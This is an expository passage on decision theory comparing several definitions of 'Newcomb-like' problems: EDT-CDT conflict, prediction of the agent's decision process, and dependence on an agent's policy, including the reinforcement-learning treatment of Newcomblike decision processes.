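One objection to the conflict criterion is that changing only the sums of money can change whether a problem counts as Newcomb-like. If the prize with the 50.02% predictor is $3 million instead of $1 million, the advantage of one-boxing as news rises to $1,200 and the theories conflict. Neal gives an example in which a smaller prize removes the conflict. With the usual sums, a conflict requires an accuracy above 50.05%, but if the prize is only ten times the sure amount, it requires more than 55%. With a 52% predictor, the problem is therefore Newcomb-like if the prize is $1 million but not if it is $10,000. Because people can value money differently, the same boxes and predictor could even be a Newcomb-like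 problem for one person and not for another.

A criterion for testing decision theories can depend on the agent's values, since neither theory gives advice until those values are fixed. But this dependence is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how common a certain kind of correlation is, because the answer would depend on what each person wants.

The payoffs are also the only difference between the broad definition and this one. Suppose that a state is more probable given *a* than given *b*, and that neither act affects it. A large enough prize if the state obtains, together with a small bonus for choosing *b*, will make EDT favour *a* and CDT favour *b*. A decision therefore meets the broad definition if some set of payoffs would make the theories conflict, and the narrow one if its actual payoffs do.

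### Which causal decision theory?

CDT has several formulations, and the criterion must specify one. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent advice in cases that meet their background assumptions. Their advice can differ in other cases.

One of Ahmed's bets, as Kment presents it, shows how. An agent who is certain that the world is deterministic can raise an arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that the arm stays down. Each act is a bet on P:

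| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Given determinism, P is true if and only if the arm stays down. Raising the arm is therefore certain to lose $1 and keeping it down is certain to gain $1, so EDT recommends keeping it down.

CDT's advice depends on what would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. On the usual account, the past would have been the same until just before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. P's truth value then does not depend on the act, so raising the arm is $9 better and CDT conflicts with EDT. On a rival account, the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. P would then have been false if the agent had raised the arm, so CDT agrees with EDT. Kment does not think the rival account rescues CDT, because the conflict returns when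 P is replaced with a slightly different proposition.

This difficulty affects even Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a causal model by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that separates a decision from its execution and in which CDT recommends one-boxing. With Spohn's version of CDT, Newcomb's problem would not be Newcomb-like, because CDT and EDT would agree.

Sjölander points to another ambiguity. If the standard formulas are read as population averages, everyone should take the act that is best on average, whereas under Sjölander's "personal decision theory" agents should maximise their own expected utility under an intervention. Suppose that smoking benefits most people but harms a minority, and that EDT recommends against it because of a lesion. For an agent who knows they belong to the minority, EDT conflicts with the population version of CDT but agrees with the personal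 one.

The obvious remedy is to specify the version of each theory, so that a decision is Newcomb-like relative to that pair. This works well for testing the pair, but writers who use different versions cannot directly compare their lists of Newcomb-like problems.

### Unstable advice

Specifying a version does not always settle what CDT recommends, because its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do. In Death in Damascus, suppose that Death's predictions are 90% accurate for either city and that the man thinks he will stay in Damascus with probability *q*. His probability that the appointment is in Damascus is then

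0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If *q* is 0.75, this probability is 0.7, and CDT recommends going to Aleppo. If he then leans towards Aleppo and *q* falls to 0.25, the probability falls to 0.3 and CDT recommends staying. Under EDT, his chance of survival is 10% in either city, so EDT is indifferent throughout. EDT therefore permits any city that CDT recommends, and the decision fails the strict criterion. It meets the looser one at every value of *q* except 0.5, where CDT is also indifferent.

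The verdict is harder to settle when EDT has a preference. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a demon has predicted which one of three boxes the agent will take. A transparent box always holds £100, and the contents of a red and a green box depend on the prediction:

| | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
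| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the demon is almost always right, EDT recommends the red box, which it values at close to £120. CDT agrees as long as the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely. But once the agent decides on red, she should think the demon probably predicted red, and CDT then recommends green. If she then leans towards green, CDT recommends the transparent box. The theories agree at the start of deliberation and conflict later, so whether the criterion counts the case as Newcomb-like depends on when it is applied.

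Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to fix that point. One is to look for a self-ratifying act, which is an act that is still best assuming the agent does it. Going to either city fails this test, but tossing a coin would pass if Death could not predict how it lands. James Joyce instead requires the agent to deliberate until its beliefs and preferences reach an equilibrium. In Death in Damascus this happens when *q* is 0.5, and CDT is then indifferent between the cities, as EDT is. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) presents a version of CDT whose recommendations do not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act.

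Even when an equilibrium determines CDT's verdict, a case where CDT and EDT conflict may differ greatly from Newcomb's problem. Spencer describes an agent who can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or used a fair coin to choose the box if it predicted the envelope. At Joyce's equilibrium, each box has an even chance of holding the $100, so CDT values it at $50 and rejects the envelope. With a 90% predictor, EDT values each box at only $10 and takes the envelope. The theories conflict even though no act is better than another in every state, whereas in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is better than one-boxing in every state. Spencer reports a strong intuition that the envelope is the only rational choice. If that is right, EDT gives the correct answer and the decision is not a Newcomb problem in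 Lewis's sense.

### Verdicts on the test cases

Three of the five cases meet the strict criterion, on the usual assumptions about evidence and causation.

| Test case | EDT recommends | CDT recommends | Conflict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Met |
| 50.02% predictor | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | Not met |
| Smoking lesion | Not smoking | Smoking | Met |
| Dilemma against a copy | Staying silent | Confessing | Met |
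| Death in Damascus | Either city | Depends on the man's expectations | Not met |

In the smoking lesion problem, the textbook chapter assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −7 and not smoking has a value of −2. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever the probability of cancer. The conflict disappears if the agent's desire to smoke screens off the lesion from the act.

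If the other prisoner is a copy of the agent, the expected sentence under EDT is one year for silence and five for confession, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing because it shortens the agent's sentence whatever the copy does. The two theories can also conflict when the prisoners are not identical. With the same penalties and an 80% chance that the other prisoner makes the same choice, the expected sentence under EDT is 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession.

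An exact copy raises a problem about causation that a merely similar prisoner does not. Two copies' choices remain linked even for someone who knows their shared source code, and Oesterheld sets such cases aside because standard causal graphs cannot represent this kind of link. If this logical dependence counts as causal, CDT also recommends silence, and the case no longer meets the criterion.

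## Definition by prediction of the agent's own decision process

The smoking lesion meets the conflict criterion, but a gene that inclines people to smoke seems to have little in common with a predictor that studies how someone thinks. Some philosophers therefore hold that a correlation between act and state, however strong, makes a decision Newcomb-like only if it runs through whatever produces the agent's choice. Joyce describes this source as a brain state, and the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as a computation.

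### An earlier brain state

Joyce sets out five conditions for a Newcomb problem in his chapter of the 2018 collection, *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*. Gallow reports three of them:

- For each act A there is a "type-A" brain state. The agent is certain that it will do A if and only if it was in that state at an earlier time.
- The agent believes that the prediction correlates with its brain state at that earlier time.
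- There is no backward causation, so the choice does not bring about the earlier prediction.

The first condition lets the agent treat its act as a perfect sign of its earlier state:

P(one-boxing predicted | one-boxing) = P(one-boxing predicted | one-boxing brain state)

A predictor that reads brain states with 90% accuracy is then also 90% accurate about acts.

The condition is demanding because it requires certainty. An agent who sees a 1% chance of changing its mind after the brain scan fails it, even though the agent's choice would still be strong evidence about the prediction. However, an agent who meets the condition cannot think that a last-minute decision could fool the predictor. Gallow points out that if the agent also thinks its intentions necessitate its acts, it must regard those intentions as correlated with the prediction too.

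According to Gallow, Joyce's five conditions imply that EDT and CDT give different advice. Any decision that meets them all therefore also meets the conflict criterion.

The three conditions above do much less to exclude the smoking lesion. Suppose everyone who smokes was in a smoking-type brain state beforehand, and the lesion makes this state more likely. The brain state then correlates with cancer, just as the agent's earlier brain state correlates with the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If cancer can stand in for the prediction, as it does when philosophers offer the lesion as a realistic Newcomb problem, the case may satisfy all three conditions.

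### Pseudo-Newcomb problems

Joyce's chapter also defends CDT against alleged counterexamples in which choosing an act is evidence that another act would have been better. He appears to call these cases "pseudo-Newcomb problems." They have a predictor and a correlation, but no single act is best under every prediction.

Gallow illustrates them with two vials, one of poison and one of water. The agent must drink one, and a predictor with 60% accuracy has put the poison in the vial it expected the agent to choose. For a trivial fee, the agent can let a coin decide instead, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. The chance of survival is 40% if the agent chooses directly and 50% with the coin, so EDT recommends paying the fee.

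Under Joyce's version of CDT, the agent should reject the coin, because at the equilibrium the theory requires, each vial seems to offer a 50% chance of survival without the fee. The agent then "picks", Joyce's term for selecting among equally good acts in a way that ignores differences in utility. Gallow objects that the agent is still 60% likely to pick the poison. Under Joyce's theory, the agent should even pay for the coin if the alternative were leaving its future self to pick.

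Joyce calls picking arational, but the predictor foresees it as well as any other choice. The vials therefore count as a case of prediction only if "whatever produces the choice" includes more than the agent's reasoning. The vials could also satisfy the three conditions above. They differ more obviously from Newcomb's problem in their payoffs, since two-boxing gains an extra $1,000 under either prediction, while neither vial is safer under both.

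This difference affects whether CDT's advice stays the same during deliberation. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce discusses similar examples by the philosopher Andy Egan and replies that Egan makes agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. In Newcomb's problem, information about what the agent is likely to do never changes CDT's advice.

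### Predicting and interfering

Talbott (1987), in *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems*, calls a Newcomb problem standard if the predictor genuinely predicts the agent's decision. In a non-standard problem, the predictor interferes with the decision so that the agent chooses as predicted, and can therefore have a perfect record without any skill at prediction. Talbott argues that common-cause cases, especially those with genetically influenced choices, are equivalent to non-standard problems.

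A predictor could write "two boxes" in a notebook, leave the opaque box empty, and then give the agent a drug that makes taking both boxes hard to resist. This predictor may be right as often as an honest one. But the notebook entry explains the agent's choice, whereas an honest predictor writes the entry because of how the agent is going to choose. A lesion resembles the drug because it raises the risk of cancer and separately pushes the agent towards smoking.

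Talbott also maintains that causal and evidential theories, when properly qualified, disagree only about standard problems. If so, the smoking lesion fails the conflict criterion too.

Newcomb's problem also seems to involve a common cause. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, identify it as the agent's psychological make-up, which leads to both the choice and the contents of the box. In a causal graph, a disposition with arrows to the act and the prediction has the same structure as a lesion with arrows to smoking and cancer. So the presence of a common cause cannot distinguish Talbott's two classes.

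Talbott's distinction needs an account of what the common cause is. A disposition to one-box is part of how the agent decides, so a predictor who studies it is studying the decision process. A lesion seems to act on that process from outside. But the boundary is not sharp, because a gene that gives someone a lifelong taste for tobacco also helps shape their psychology.

### Dependence on a shared computation

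Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) draws the boundary in terms of computation. The theory extends causal networks to represent uncertainty about correlated computational processes, and it treats the agent as one of these processes. The agent chooses as though it were determining the output of its computation wherever that computation occurs. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a similar agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but makes the choice CDT recommends in common-cause cases.

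In Yudkowsky's common-cause case, a gene called CGTA makes people more likely to chew gum and more likely to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups, even if chewers die more often overall because so many of them carry the gene.

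The agent's decision computation plays no part in producing the gene, so a different output would not change the gene. But if a predictor works out what the computation will output, a different output would have led to a different prediction. Under the computational version of the process criterion, a decision is therefore Newcomb-like if some state that matters to the agent depends on the output of its decision computation in some way other than through the act itself.

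Yudkowsky distinguishes action-determined from decision-determined problems. In an action-determined problem, the agent affects the payoff only through the act it performs. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff can also depend on what the agent would decide, but not on how the agent reaches that decision.

Parfit's hitchhiker is decision-determined without being action-determined. A driver who is good at reading faces finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if they would pay on reaching town. Whether the hitchhiker reaches town therefore depends partly on what they would do there.

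Newcomb's problem as Nozick originally stated it is not decision-determined, because the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to let a random event decide. Someone who takes one box because of a coin toss will probably find it empty, whereas someone who makes the same choice by reflection will probably find the million. Defining "Newcomb-like" as "decision-determined" would therefore be odd, since it would exclude the problem that gave the class its name.

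Under functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to timeless decision theory, an agent should choose how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave. The decision function is the procedure that takes in the agent's situation and returns a choice. A copy of the agent and an accurate simulation in a predictor's computer are both instances of this function, but a gene is not.

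Dependence between such instances differs from ordinary correlation. In a standard causal graph, two variables become independent once all their common causes are known, provided neither causes the other. Suppose that the agent knows the source code it shares with a copy, but has not worked out what the code will do, and considers silence and confession equally likely. Then

P(copy silent | code) = 0.5

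P(copy silent | code, agent silent) = 1

If the code is the only common cause, the graph implies that these two probabilities are equal. The two acts remain linked because the agent's own act reveals something about the code that the agent had not yet deduced. Oesterheld calls this a logical dependence and suggests two ways to represent it. One is to add a logical node for the abstract algorithm's output, as a common cause of both acts. The other is to extend causal graphs with non-causal links, which would require a new formulation of CDT.

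Adding a logical node makes the graph fit the probabilities, but the recommended act still depends on which node the agent imagines changing. If the agent imagines an outside intervention on its own act, it cuts the arrow from the logical node to that act and leaves the copy's act unchanged, so CDT still recommends confession. If the agent instead imagines changing the logical node, both acts change and silence is better.

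### Separating a decision from its rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* represents this choice more explicitly. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism, which is another variable that fixes the probabilities of its values given its ordinary causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, the graph contains these arrows:

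D̃ → D

D̃ → P̃ → P

D → U ← P

Here P is the prediction, P̃ is the mechanism that produces it, and U is the agent's utility. CDT intervenes on D, which has no effect on P. FDT intervenes on D̃, which affects the agent's utility through both the decision and the prediction.

Under the process criterion as restated in this notation, a correlation runs through the agent's decision process if the graph has a path of arrows from D̃ to the relevant state that does not pass through D.

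The copy case shows why it matters how one reads the arrows. Let T be the copy's act and T̃ the rule behind it. On a physical reading, the shared source code S produces two separate rules:

S → D̃ → D

S → T̃ → T

An intervention on the agent's rule then leaves the copy's rule alone. On a logical reading, it changes both rules, so the graph has the arrows

D̃ → D

D̃ → T̃ → T

Let *q* be the probability that the copy stays silent, when the agent's choice does not affect it. The prison terms in the test case then give the following expected sentences:

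| Calculation | If the agent is silent | If the agent confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on D, in either graph | 1 year | 5 years |
| Intervening on D or D̃, in the physical graph | 8 − 7q years | 5 − 5q years |
| Intervening on D̃, in the logical graph | 1 year | 5 years |

In the physical graph, confession shortens the sentence by 3 − 2q years, which is at least one year. An agent that uses this graph therefore confesses against a copy, even if it chooses a rule instead of an act. The same rule-choosing agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction mechanism responds to its rule. The copy case meets the process criterion only on the logical reading.

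Although the version with two transparent boxes fails the evidential test, the criterion also covers it, because the contents still depend on the agent's rule. The set-up has to specify what the predictor forecasts, because an agent might follow the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". If the predictor fills the box exactly when it expects one-boxing, this agent always proves it wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* avoids the problem by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

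### When do two processes compute the same thing?

Two computers that run identical code with identical inputs are an easy case for the computational version. Most predictors in the literature are harder to classify. A predictor might interview the agent, scan their brain, or look up how people of the same age and education usually choose. A forecast based on age and education partly tracks the person's decision process if those traits affect how the person reasons about the boxes, but it is more like the gum gene if they only correlate with the choice. There is no agreed standard for how much of someone's reasoning a process must reproduce to count as the same computation.

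Whether two agents run the same computation can be disputed even when their code is identical. Suppose two robots run the same program, but one has crossed wires, so that the signal for silence makes it confess. They run the same computation if its output is the signal, but different computations if its output is the behaviour. Either way, each robot's act reveals the other's. A good criterion should probably count this dependence, but it cannot do so by requiring that both robots act the same way.

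Classical logic cannot determine what else would be different if a computation gave a different output. If the agent's code in fact returns "confess" on a given input, then supposing that it returns "stay silent" on the same input is a contradiction. This is much like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

An agent that has not yet worked out the output of its decision process can still assign a probability to each possible output, which is all EDT requires to condition on the agent's act. FDT also requires the agent to determine whether a near-copy with one altered line of code would have stayed silent too, or whether an interviewer would have made a different forecast.

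*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* acknowledges that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn these answers from observation and experiment. Random assignment can reveal physical effects, but no experiment can make a deterministic program return different outputs for the same input. The paper concludes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

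This problem matters less for a definition than for a decision theory, because one can often see that a state depends on the agent's computation without being able to calculate every consequence of a different output. The case of the copy clearly involves such dependence, and the case of the gum gene clearly does not. But it is unclear whether the definition covers an interviewer who picks up only part of how the agent thinks.

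### The smoking lesion and the other test cases

Descriptions of lesion problems rarely explain how the lesion makes people act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss Murder Lesion, an alleged counterexample to FDT in which a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. They argue that FDT gives the right verdict once the case is correctly spelled out. The smoking lesion problem likewise needs an account of how the lesion makes people smoke.

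If the lesion bypasses deliberation and makes the hand reach for a cigarette, smoking is not an output of the agent's decision process. More plausibly, the lesion produces a craving, which the decision process takes as an input. A different decision would change neither the craving nor the lesion. The craving may also screen off the lesion from the act, which is the basis of the tickle defence.

The lesion might instead alter the decision rule, for example by making people more likely to follow CDT. Following that rule would then be evidence of having the lesion. But the lesion would still causally influence both the rule and cancer, and intervening on the rule would change neither the lesion nor the cancer. In Newcomb's problem, the rule causally influences the prediction mechanism. This difference in causal direction gives Talbott's distinction a basis even if both cases involve a common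 cause.

The smoking lesion therefore fails the process criterion on each of these accounts. Arbital is also interested in logical dependence but does not use the criterion, and it counts correlations between genes and behaviour as Newcomb-like. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that philosophers question whether the smoking lesion is well defined.

| Test case | Link between the state and the decision process | Computational version | Joyce's five conditions |
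|---|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor | The forecast may track how the agent decides | Met if it does | Can be met |
| 50.02% predictor | The forecast may track this very slightly | Met if it does | Not met |
| Smoking lesion | The lesion may affect the process, but not the reverse | Not met | Met at most loosely |
| Dilemma against a copy | The same program produces both acts | Met on the logical reading | Met at most loosely |
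| Death in Damascus | The appointment follows a forecast of the man's choice | Met if the forecast tracks how he decides | Not met |

Accuracy alone does not determine whether a predictor meets the computational version. Suppose that a predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent in 4 rounds out of every 10,000 and tosses a fair coin in the rest. Its accuracy is

0.0004 × 1 + 0.9996 × 0.5 = 0.5002

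The prediction then depends slightly on the agent's computation, and Yudkowsky sets no minimum for this dependence. Another predictor might reach the same 50.02% accuracy by using a gene that is slightly more common among one-boxers. It would fail the criterion, even though the agent's probabilities would be identical. The same distinction holds at 90% accuracy, which a predictor could reach by simulating the agent in 80% of rounds and tossing a coin in the others. The 50.02% predictor fails Joyce's conditions however it works, because EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

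Death in Damascus meets the computational version if Death's forecasts track the man's reasoning, even though neither city is better than the other in every state. The case cannot meet all of Joyce's conditions, because those conditions imply that EDT and CDT conflict, and at Joyce's equilibrium the cities are equally good according to both theories.

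## Definition by dependence on the agent's policy

Reinforcement learning researchers call a decision Newcomb-like if its results depend on the agent's policy as well as on the act. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent selects acts. Someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads performs the same act as someone who was always going to take one box, but their policies differ, so a predictor may treat them differently.

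*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose that in a trial, the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days have fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks better. But if a manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn this and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial compared careful and aggressive acts under one fixed policy, so it could not show the effect of changing the policy.

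### Markov and Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and the act, not on how the agent chose the act.

Bell and colleagues generalise this model to the Newcomblike decision process (NDP), which has the policy π as a further input. Write T(s, a, π) for the probabilities of the next state and R(s, a, π) for those of the reward. Every MDP is also an NDP in which π happens to make no difference, so a test for Newcomb-like problems has to require real dependence. For some state s, act a and policies π and π′,

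T(s, a, π) ≠ T(s, a, π′) or R(s, a, π) ≠ R(s, a, π′)

This fits the paper's own usage, which calls a setting only partly Newcomblike if most of it responds to acts alone.

The test does not mention predictors or evidence, and it does not require causal independence. It therefore covers a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows how often the agent plays each move. In the driving example, the policy causes the other drivers to bully the cars, because they have read about the cars or met them before, but careful driving on a given day does not cause the bullying that day.

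One could treat such cases as games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds. Bell and colleagues prefer NDPs because players in game theory choose their best response, whereas the environment in an NDP may respond in any way. Most drivers, for example, probably do not reason accurately about rare events such as crashes.

### A predictor that foresees the policy

In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent one-boxes. The predictor foresees *p* but not the act itself, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*, as in Aaronson's variant. The average rewards are:

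- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 5 + 10p
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, yet the best policy is to one-box for certain. When the agent raises *p*, its probability of one-boxing, by 0.1, it loses 0.5 on average by forgoing the sure 5 more often, but gains 1 on average because the probability of a full box also rises by 0.1.

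This problem is not quite Newcomb-like in the evidential sense. For an agent that knows its own policy, the act is no evidence about the box:

P(full | one-boxing, p) = P(full | two-boxing, p) = p

Given the agent's policy, the act provides no further evidence about the prediction, so the act is informative only to an agent that is unsure of its policy. For example, if the agent considers every value of *p* equally likely, the probability of a full box is 2/3 given one-boxing and 1/3 given two-boxing.

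In a similar case described by Neal, half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and a predictor who can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the box is full, and so knows that the prediction will be right if the random device selects one box and wrong if it selects two. This violates Neal's condition that nothing the participant knows should change the predictor's accuracy given the act. Neal therefore suggests a weaker condition for random choices, which requires only that the overall chance of a correct prediction stay the same.

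### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings in each state and adjust these estimates after every reward. These agents mostly perform the act with the highest estimate but occasionally try others.

Suppose such an agent starts by one-boxing almost every time, so the opaque box is nearly always full. One-boxing then earns about 10. On the rare occasions when the agent two-boxes, it earns about 15, so its estimate for two-boxing rises above its estimate for one-boxing, and it switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty more and more often. Both estimates fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead, and the agent ends up two-boxing for a reward of 5.

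The general result uses strongly ratifiable policies. Let q(a | s, π) be the expected reward, including discounted future rewards, of doing *a* in state *s* under policy π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it selects an act with positive probability only when no other act has a higher *q* under that same policy. This applies the idea of a self-ratifying act to whole policies.

The theorem requires that the learner become greedy in the limit, meaning that it almost always chooses an act with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Any policy to which such a learner converges is strongly ratifiable in all the states that it visits infinitely often, because if a better act were available, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from the policy.

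In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that satisfies the conditions therefore cannot settle on one-boxing, although one-boxing earns twice as much. This result depends on continued exploration, because an agent that stops trying two-boxing may keep underestimating it and one-box forever. For agents that may stop exploring, the paper proves only that all the acts a limiting policy uses must be equally good, which holds for any policy that always selects the same act.

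The best policy can also be ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus. If survival is worth 10 and Death foresees the probability *p* of staying in Damascus, the policy has an expected value of 20*p*(1 − *p*). The policy *p* = 0.5 has the highest expected value, 5, and is the only strongly ratifiable one. Always going to the same city has a value of 0. An MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic optimal policy.

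A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. One common type of learner gives nearly all the probability to the act with the highest estimated value. It can never approach an even split, so its policy never converges in Death in Damascus. Softmax learners can mix more evenly because they give each act a probability that rises with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

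Slow adjustment does not always help. The paper constructs a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is an even three-way split, but learning tends to move an agent close to that split further away from it. A softmax learner's policy then almost surely never converges.

### Does the criterion exclude Newcomb's problem?

Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Each act then brings the same rewards with the same probabilities under every policy, so an ordinary MDP can model the problem and it does not meet the definition. Here, by contrast, a value-based learner's estimates would approach the values that EDT gives the two acts, so with the 90% predictor it would settle on one-boxing.

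A definition of "Newcomb-like" that excludes the usual form of Newcomb's problem is awkward. The paper's defence is that its version is more realistic for AI systems, since a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and anyone who knows its source code may be able to predict the probabilities of its choices.

Nozick's original version of the problem does better on this test than later versions because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. The same act therefore brings different rewards under different policies, so the decision passes, but only because of a clause that plays no part in the usual argument for either choice. Neal considers the clause unmotivated and compares it to a rule that the box stays empty if the agent uses logarithms while deliberating.

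The MDP version also omits the fact that the predictor filled the box before the choice, which matters to CDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* explains the effect of such omissions using models in which a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, influences both the act and the result. A modeller can merge all the hidden states into one and keep the same probabilities for acts and observations. EDT's advice does not change, because it depends only on those probabilities. But CDT now agrees with EDT when it evaluates acts one at a time, because the act can no longer be evidence about a hidden state. The MDP version of Newcomb's problem is simplified in this way, so the problem looks ordinary only because the model omits the source of the dispute. The paper leaves open which uncertainties belong in the hidden state.

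### Policies as plans

A policy can differ from an act even if the agent never randomises, because it also specifies what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* considers what this means for EDT. When an agent with several decisions ahead predicts its next observation *e* from the history *h*, it can condition on its next act or on its whole future policy:

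P(e | h, a) or P(e | h, a, π)

Conditioning on the whole policy and conditioning on the next act are the same for a single decision, but they differ in an extended version of the toxoplasmosis dilemma. The agent may later meet a kitten, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole policy reasons that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is free of the parasite, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act does not have this evidence yet, so it pays the doctor. Under CDT the two do not differ, because an intervention on a later act is not evidence about anything earlier.

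In this example, the policy is evidence about the parasite but has no effect on it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on the website LessWrong, offers a definition in which the environment responds to the plan itself. In the essay, a "Newcombian problem" is a function ν that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation:

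ν(π, o₁ … oₙ) = probabilities of oₙ₊₁

A loss function then scores the results. In an ordinary environment, the acts performed so far would replace π. The essay's version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and no randomising, is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxers find a full box and two-boxers an empty one. This agrees with the footnote by Bell and colleagues.

Two of the essay's other examples depend on the policy in a way that no relabelling of the final act can capture:

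- Counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if and only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
- XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter only if it is true. The letter states that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Owners who would pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose $10,990 on average. Owners who would refuse receive it 1% of the time and lose $10,000.

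Counterfactual mugging is Newcomb-like under this definition but not under the earlier ones. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and is not evidence of any benefit. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing, so the decision fails the evidential and conflict criteria. It meets the policy criterion because the reward on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

An agent may be unable to learn about a problem that depends on its plans for situations that never arise. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that a perfect predictor puts in the million if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it there. An agent that would take both never sees the million, so it never observes how much its policy loses. The essay's infra-Bayesian learner can therefore settle on the wrong policy. The essay excludes such cases with a condition called pseudocausality, which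 says that a policy must be just as good as the best one if it differs only in situations it never encounters. The problem also disappears if the predictor sometimes errs by putting in the million for agents who would take both boxes. Taking one box on seeing the million then becomes best for the learner once there are enough rounds.

### Dependence functions

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make policy dependence more precise by dividing the environment into "dependants", such as predictors and similar agents, and assigning each a dependence function F. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the dependant one-boxes, or predicts one-boxing, with probability F(p). For a copy that randomises separately, and for the predictor in the NDP above, F(p) = p. For a predictor with 75% accuracy, F(p) = 0.25 +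 0.5p.

The two papers use "Newcomblike" differently, although Oesterheld worked on both. Cooper and colleagues reserve the word for problems in which CDT and EDT recommend different actions. They ask whether CDT can still endorse the ex ante optimal policy, the one the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Their approach treats a prediction as a simulation. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one. Suppose it considers both equally likely. As the simulation, it would cause the predictor to add $1,000,000 by one-boxing. As the real agent, it would lose $1,000. One-boxing is then better by causal standards too:

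0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A predictor could achieve 75% accuracy by tossing a fair coin, then simulating the agent on tails and deciding at random whether to fill the box on heads. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should give to being the simulation, and the main answers are 1/4 and 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both, by $249,250 and about $332,667 respectively.

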